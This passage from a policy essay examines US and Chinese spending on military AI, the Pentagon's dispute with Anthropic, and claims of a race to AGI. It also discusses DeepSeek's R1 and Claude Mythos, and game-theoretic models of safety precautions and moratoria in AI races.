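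Kempkey and colleagues argue that such wars affect spending elsewhere. A weapon that has worked in combat is more convincing than one that has worked only on a test range, so other governments feel pressure to buy it or defend against it. After drones proved decisive in Ukraine, several governments moved money into autonomous systems and defences against them. The Pentagon's request for $14.4 billion to protect its sites fits this pattern well, because any enemy with cheap drones could threaten them and the request does not depend on a forecast of Chinese forces.

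Kempkey and colleagues caution in the same paper that much of the investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. They also cite Paul Scharre, who studies military technology and thinks "arms race" is the wrong label. Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted like battleships, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending in a true arms race. The April request looks like an exception to his second point, but Congress has not approved it, and the committees' bills would bring a much smaller increase.

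Kempkey and colleagues are much more confident that smaller wars speed up military AI than that this makes war between great powers more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have caused extremely heavy losses in massed tank attacks. If AI helps the defender, Jervis's argument about offence and defence suggests that the security dilemma should ease. The danger is greater if leaders believe AI favours whoever strikes first, because each side would then fear waiting.

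There is some evidence of supplier influence. The $16.9 billion for buying drones was meant partly to show firms that orders would continue, so that they would invest in factories. Roll Call traced the Pentagon's drone programme to money that Jerry Lewis, a California congressman, added to the 1994 defence spending law. That money led to the Predator drone and later the MQ-9. General Atomics, the California company that makes the MQ-9, donates to members of both parties through its employees and a political committee. One of the top recipients in the 2024 campaign was Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending.

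These donations explain little about the 2027 request, because the MQ-9 is large and expensive and the Pentagon was stressing small, cheap aircraft. Calvert's subcommittee also gave the drone group no more than the amount requested in the regular budget. Suppliers stood to gain from the plan, but there is much better evidence that officials had learned from Ukraine and were preparing for a war in the Pacific.

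Neither motive explains the size of the drone request very well. No new Chinese weapon appeared early in 2026 that called for a fourfold increase. The July 2025 law had given defence about $152 billion outside the regular budget, and officials expected one more chance to use the same method again before the elections. Hurst called the request a "generational investment". Political opportunity probably influenced the total more than any estimate of how many drones a war with China would require.

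### Chinese military AI

China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, had predicted that "intelligent" warfare was approaching and accused the United States of intensifying competition among major countries. It also admitted that the Chinese military "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Chinese officials argued for speed because of this lag, whereas Hegseth did so because the United States was ahead. Like most public statements, neither document is strong evidence of why the two governments spent the money.

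China tries to get civilian technology into its armed forces through a policy called military–civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The government expects companies, universities and the military to share research, equipment and staff. American officials have often cited the policy as a reason to restrict sales to civilian Chinese firms, since a chip sold to a company could help the military.

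China publishes no total for military AI spending, so researchers use purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

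These records leave out secret contracts, and they cannot show whether a particular purchase was a response to an American one. They do show that both militaries depend on civilian organisations for much of the AI they want, so each government has to persuade or compel those organisations to help.

China also learns from other countries' wars. According to Kempkey and colleagues, China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones and exchanges battlefield lessons with Russia, Iran and North Korea. If American and Chinese planners both study Ukraine and then buy similar drones, their spending will rise together even if neither is responding to the other. Economists had the same problem when they tried to detect arms races from budgets.

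### Who pays for AI research?

Large technology companies spend far more on AI than any military. In October 2026 Fortune reported four companies' planned capital spending for the year, which includes data centres and chips. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, about sixteen times what the Pentagon requested for AI computing and did not receive. The companies build mainly to serve commercial customers.

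In AI, companies decide which large models to train, and the Pentagon adapts the results. In American university physics in the 1950s, by contrast, defence-related agencies paid for almost all basic research. Hegseth's 30-day rule keeps the current arrangement, since under it the Pentagon is to receive models soon after the public does. Military money probably has more influence on research into narrower problems whose solutions have few civilian buyers, such as recognising targets or controlling drones while an enemy is jamming their signals.

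Capital spending is only a rough measure of research, because most of it pays for buildings and equipment that also serve customers. But researchers need that equipment to train and test large models, so the companies that own it strongly influence what researchers can study.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal AI research programme, by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a platform that lets scientists use AI with federal computers and data. Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but an executive order cannot provide new money. In his January memorandum, Hegseth planned to use the same platform for military work, so the mission is dual-use from the start.

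The White House treated the AI race as a reason to buy computers and weapons, but much less as a reason to support civilian basic research. For 2026 it proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion in January 2026, but the White House again proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for 2027. After Sputnik, by contrast, Congress more than tripled the agency's budget in a single year.

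The Pentagon's own research budget did better. Three committees had finished their bills by August, and Forecast International found that all three wanted to add between $0.7 billion and $2.2 billion to the regular request for research, development and testing. The Senate's November draft provided $203 billion. But most of this money pays for developing and testing weapons. Basic research has received only two or three billion dollars a year in recent budgets, so university scientists may gain little even from a large increase in the total.

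### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memorandum also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers' own rules would not limit what the armed forces could lawfully do. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was already in use on classified networks.

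Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. In late February 2026 officials threatened both to cut Anthropic off as a supply-chain risk and to use emergency powers to make it cooperate. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, pointed out that these threats were contradictory because officials were treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

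On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

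The Pentagon could find another supplier quickly, so it did not depend entirely on one company. But the six-month allowance suggests that removing a model from military systems was hard, and every likely replacement came from another commercial developer. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because the contract could earn it less than 2 per cent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate it reported that month. A shipyard that depended on naval orders would have found it much harder to refuse the Admiralty.

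Government-owned data centres would give the Pentagon more control over where models run and who can switch them off. To build a leading model of its own, it would also need the researchers who train such models, most of whom work for AI companies.

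## The claim that the United States and China are racing to AGI

Many American officials and executives say their country is racing China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Some of them expect AGI to speed up AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the first country to build AGI could gain a military lead that no rival could close. The claim that the two countries are racing is harder to check than a count of missiles because it depends on China's intentions as well as its capabilities.

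### How the claim spread

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The journalist Yi-Ling Lu based the article on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and two other colleagues. Most of the table below comes from that article, but the 2024 entry comes from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

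| Date | Claim | Request or goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China's State Council publishes an AI plan | World leadership in AI by 2030 | American defence circles warn of a contest as important as the space race |
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly tells US intelligence officials that China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding | OpenAI grows on private money, including $13 billion from Microsoft |
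| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI warns about China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | The Pentagon's AI request rises from $0.8 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024; chip controls begin in October 2022 |
| 2024 | A commission that advises Congress on China calls for racing to AGI | A "Manhattan Project-like" government programme | The Genesis Mission of 2025 borrows the comparison but brings no new money |
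| January 2025 | Scale AI, a defence contractor, tells Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan | The White House adopts similar language in its Action Plan |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance" | Fewer regulations, faster building of data centres, more government purchases | Nvidia resumes sales of its H20 chip to China; the Pentagon orders the forces to become "AI-first" |

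The people who asked for a government AGI project did not get one. One official who heard Altman's claim later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale's advertisement probably changed little by itself. It ran the day after the inauguration, when Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety.

The claim had more influence on chip controls. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the controls to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the 2021 commission. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senior Biden officials increasingly worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate. This concern helps explain why they kept tightening controls that hurt American chip companies.

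The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. The chip sales to China make more sense if the administration is competing for customers than if it is trying to keep China from a decisive weapon. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the sales annoyed Washington's national security experts, who wanted to deny China chips.

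### The case that the race is real

A small lead might matter more in AI than in shipbuilding because AI can help build better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this process has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributes much faster progress since about the summer of 2026 to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If such a system made research ten times faster, a country that reached this point six months before its rival would make about five years of progress at the old speed in that time.

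Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but take the military danger seriously. They report fears that superintelligence could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the enemy's ability to retaliate. Jervis thought that having this ability made it unnecessary to match a rival's arsenal. James Fearon, whose model of arming appeared earlier, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures, but a government might not want to rely on his being right.

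Chinese companies are close enough to American ones to make the contest plausible. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin said a new model from a Chinese food delivery company was only a few months behind the leading American ones. He said the company had trained it entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, is a critic of the race claim.

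Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company cited an estimate that Huawei would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic attributed the small gap between American and Chinese models to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's outputs. If this is correct, the United States could widen its lead by blocking these practices.

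People in both countries also talk about dominance. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the government, and his promise to deny dominance to others is compatible with wanting only security.

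### Who gains from the claim

Lu and her colleagues argue that American companies have promoted the race because it serves their interests. When OpenAI advised the White House on the Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then launched a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

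AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

These examples show that the claim is useful, but not that the people making it are insincere. Some companies have also given up business. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company refused to serve any firm with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operated. However, Anthropic also gains if its Chinese competitors cannot get chips. Nvidia invokes American leadership to argue for selling those chips. Since companies with opposite interests both cite China, their use of the argument is weak evidence of what China is doing.

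The critics' funders also have a stake in the debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation works on catastrophic risks, gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research institutes that Lu believes helped to shape Biden's policy of containing China. Because the foundation has funded work on both sides of this argument, its funding is weak evidence of which side is right.

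### What Chinese plans and budgets show

Public Chinese documents mostly support Lu and her colleagues. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, and Graylin says the target is about 70 per cent within four or five years. China comes closer to the American idea in the five-year plan it released in March 2026, where it promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu considers this wording cautious and notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

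Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan-type project. They thought most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They believed there was a real race to AGI, but that it was between American companies. Lu adds that China had not moved to centralize control of its computing power, which a large state project would probably require.

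The United States spends far more than China. Graylin puts annual spending at over $1 trillion in the United States and $50 billion to $80 billion in China. His American figure looks high, but the four largest American companies alone planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, more than nine times his upper figure for China. Zhipu, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion.

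Export controls have left some Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, shorter of chips than of money, so low spending is weaker evidence about intentions than it would otherwise be. Some Chinese companies also have large ambitions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with investments of over $53 billion.

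A secret government programme, like the Manhattan Project, would not appear in public plans. But unlike the American physicists who stopped publishing in 1940, Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. Graylin says the Chinese government at first reprimanded DeepSeek's founder for doing this, then changed its mind when the world responded well. If the government had thought it was close to a decisive weapon, it would probably have stopped the releases.

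The evidence through late 2026 therefore suggests that Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the government's published priority is using AI in the economy. Rendall and colleagues similarly judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The strongest counterargument is that the government would not need its own AGI project, because if a Chinese company succeeded, officials could use military–civil fusion to bring its work into the armed forces. China clearly has a military interest in AI, but AI for drones and planning does not need to be nearly as capable as AGI.

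### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first such model, o1, only four months earlier and had said little about how it worked. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that o1's release still gave competitors the most important information, which was that the approach worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had similarly shown Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb was possible.

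R1 is weak evidence of a Chinese national project. According to Graylin, the Chinese government neither knew nor cared much about DeepSeek until its V3 and R1 models appeared. The company grew out of a hedge fund that had bought chips for automated trading, then turned to AI when the government restricted that kind of trading. American policy also helped DeepSeek, because visa restrictions kept talented students in China, where it could hire them, and chip controls pushed it to find more efficient methods.

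Americans cited DeepSeek's R1 model in support of policies they already wanted, including less regulation of American AI and tighter controls on chip exports. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's safety order. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that the United States had three to five companies able to make models at or near the frontier, and that China now had one. He had concluded that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

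404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described "hysteria" in the industry and the financial markets. It is much harder to show that R1 changed spending. The American government restricted H20 sales about three months after R1's release, but reversed the decision in July 2025. American companies kept planning enormous data centres, which they already had commercial reasons to build, even though R1 suggested that a good model might need less computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Chinese government responded to good domestic models, including DeepSeek's V3, by promoting the use of AI more strongly. Neither government began a crash programme like the Soviet one of August 1945.

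### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. A Chinese analysis published by Fudan University reported Anthropic's claim that an early version achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a test of improving computer code. At first, most outsiders had to judge Mythos from Anthropic's account, unlike R1, which anyone could download and test.

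The US government was treating Anthropic's models as something to deny to foreigners and use against rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article also mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

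The Fudan analysis focused on a different part of Anthropic's message, its proposal that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of new models. One university publication is little evidence of what the Chinese government thought. There is no good evidence that Mythos led either government to move large sums. The order on foreign access restricted the spread of knowledge but provided no money to produce more.

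### What formal models say about information

Knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model in which competing teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

A simple version of the race has two teams, each with a random level of capability between 0 and 1. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the chance that its system will not cause a catastrophe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety is higher wins. Each team considers losing as bad as a catastrophe.

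If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. Above that level, a team loses more from its lower chance of winning than it gains from the extra safety.

If both capabilities become public before the teams choose, the leader can set its safety level equal to its lead and still be sure of winning, because it stays just ahead even of a rival that takes no precautions. The lead averages one-third, which is the average difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent.

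Public information lowers the risk when the lead is large. A team that knows it is 0.7 ahead can keep the risk down to 30 per cent, but if a false claim leads it to believe it is only 0.2 ahead, it will accept a risk of 80 per cent to stay in front. An AI version of the missile gap could therefore be dangerous even if the rival did nothing in response.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the question further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Roussel and colleagues cite both models for the finding that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level, and less tempted when winning brings a smaller advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes another model in which investing in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

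These results partly support Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could "cash in" part of that lead on safety work. In the simple model, a team with a large lead can take more precautions. But it has to know that it is ahead and be willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so. They also ask how the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

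Arbel and Tokson question whether anyone could keep a large lead in AI. Rivals copy published methods, hire researchers and train on the outputs of leading models, so faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress. They accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. AI software spreads more easily than these technologies, but it runs on chips that are also hard to copy.

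### Could a moratorium serve both countries?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that any country that stopped would let its rival win. Roussel and colleagues used a model of two states to argue that this is not necessarily true. Each state either races or pauses to put safety first, and a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its system. They based this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

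If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. Pausing is therefore worth 0.5 to each if a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. If luck plays only a small part, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. Racing is then worth about 0.70 minus 0.12 times the harm from losing control. The state does better by pausing if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

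Pausing is much harder to justify if the other state is already racing. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show how harmful losing control must be to justify pausing in each case.

| Cost above which a state prefers to pause | Luck plays a small part | Luck plays a larger part |
|---|---|---|
| If the other state pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| If the other state races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

When luck matters little and the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. This is the Stag Hunt that Jervis used to describe the security dilemma, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. When luck matters more, racing brings a smaller advantage and both cost thresholds fall.

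The "moratorium" in this model is closer to slower, safer development than to a ban, because one state still wins even when both pause. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk and that the two states choose only once. A real agreement would have to last for years, and each side would need a way to check on the other. Some of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

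Inspectors who confirm that a rival is following safety rules may also reveal how close it is to winning the race. If the models of information are right, an agreement between nearly equal rivals should let inspectors report on safety precautions while disclosing no more about capabilities than necessary.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics quickly accused them of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would protect their companies.

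In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, he rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He supported talks with China on safety but wanted the United States to keep its export controls.

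*America First* offers one reason why a slowdown might preserve the American lead. If foreign models improve partly by learning from American ones, slower American releases would slow foreign progress too, while American companies could continue to make progress internally. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. China would also have little reason to welcome a slower race that the United States still wins.

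Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In his view, a small advantage in models does not obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares Anthropic's confidence in its views on China to religious dogma.

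Another objection is that limiting the pace could protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race that Amodei, its leader, wanted to slow. Sam Altman and Elon Musk run competing companies but responded favourably to the plan, which they would have had less reason to do if they had expected it to help only Anthropic.

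Hatz's review of research on nuclear history suggests why preserving the American lead could make an agreement with China harder to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy. One of the studies she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but only once each was vulnerable to the other. A plan that asks China to slow down while it is behind, and keeps it short of chips, has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

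Trump dismissed the September proposal, insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Graylin rejects the common assumption that China would never slow down. He says Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release, and that China's AI rules are stricter than Europe's. Many of these checks concern political content as well as safety, so they do not show that China would accept limits on its most capable models.

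Later that month, the two governments agreed on a smaller step during Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the term is Trump's preferred name for AI. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

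The agreement set no limit on either country's models. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. That would let them work on inspection before they have to decide who, if anyone, should slow down.
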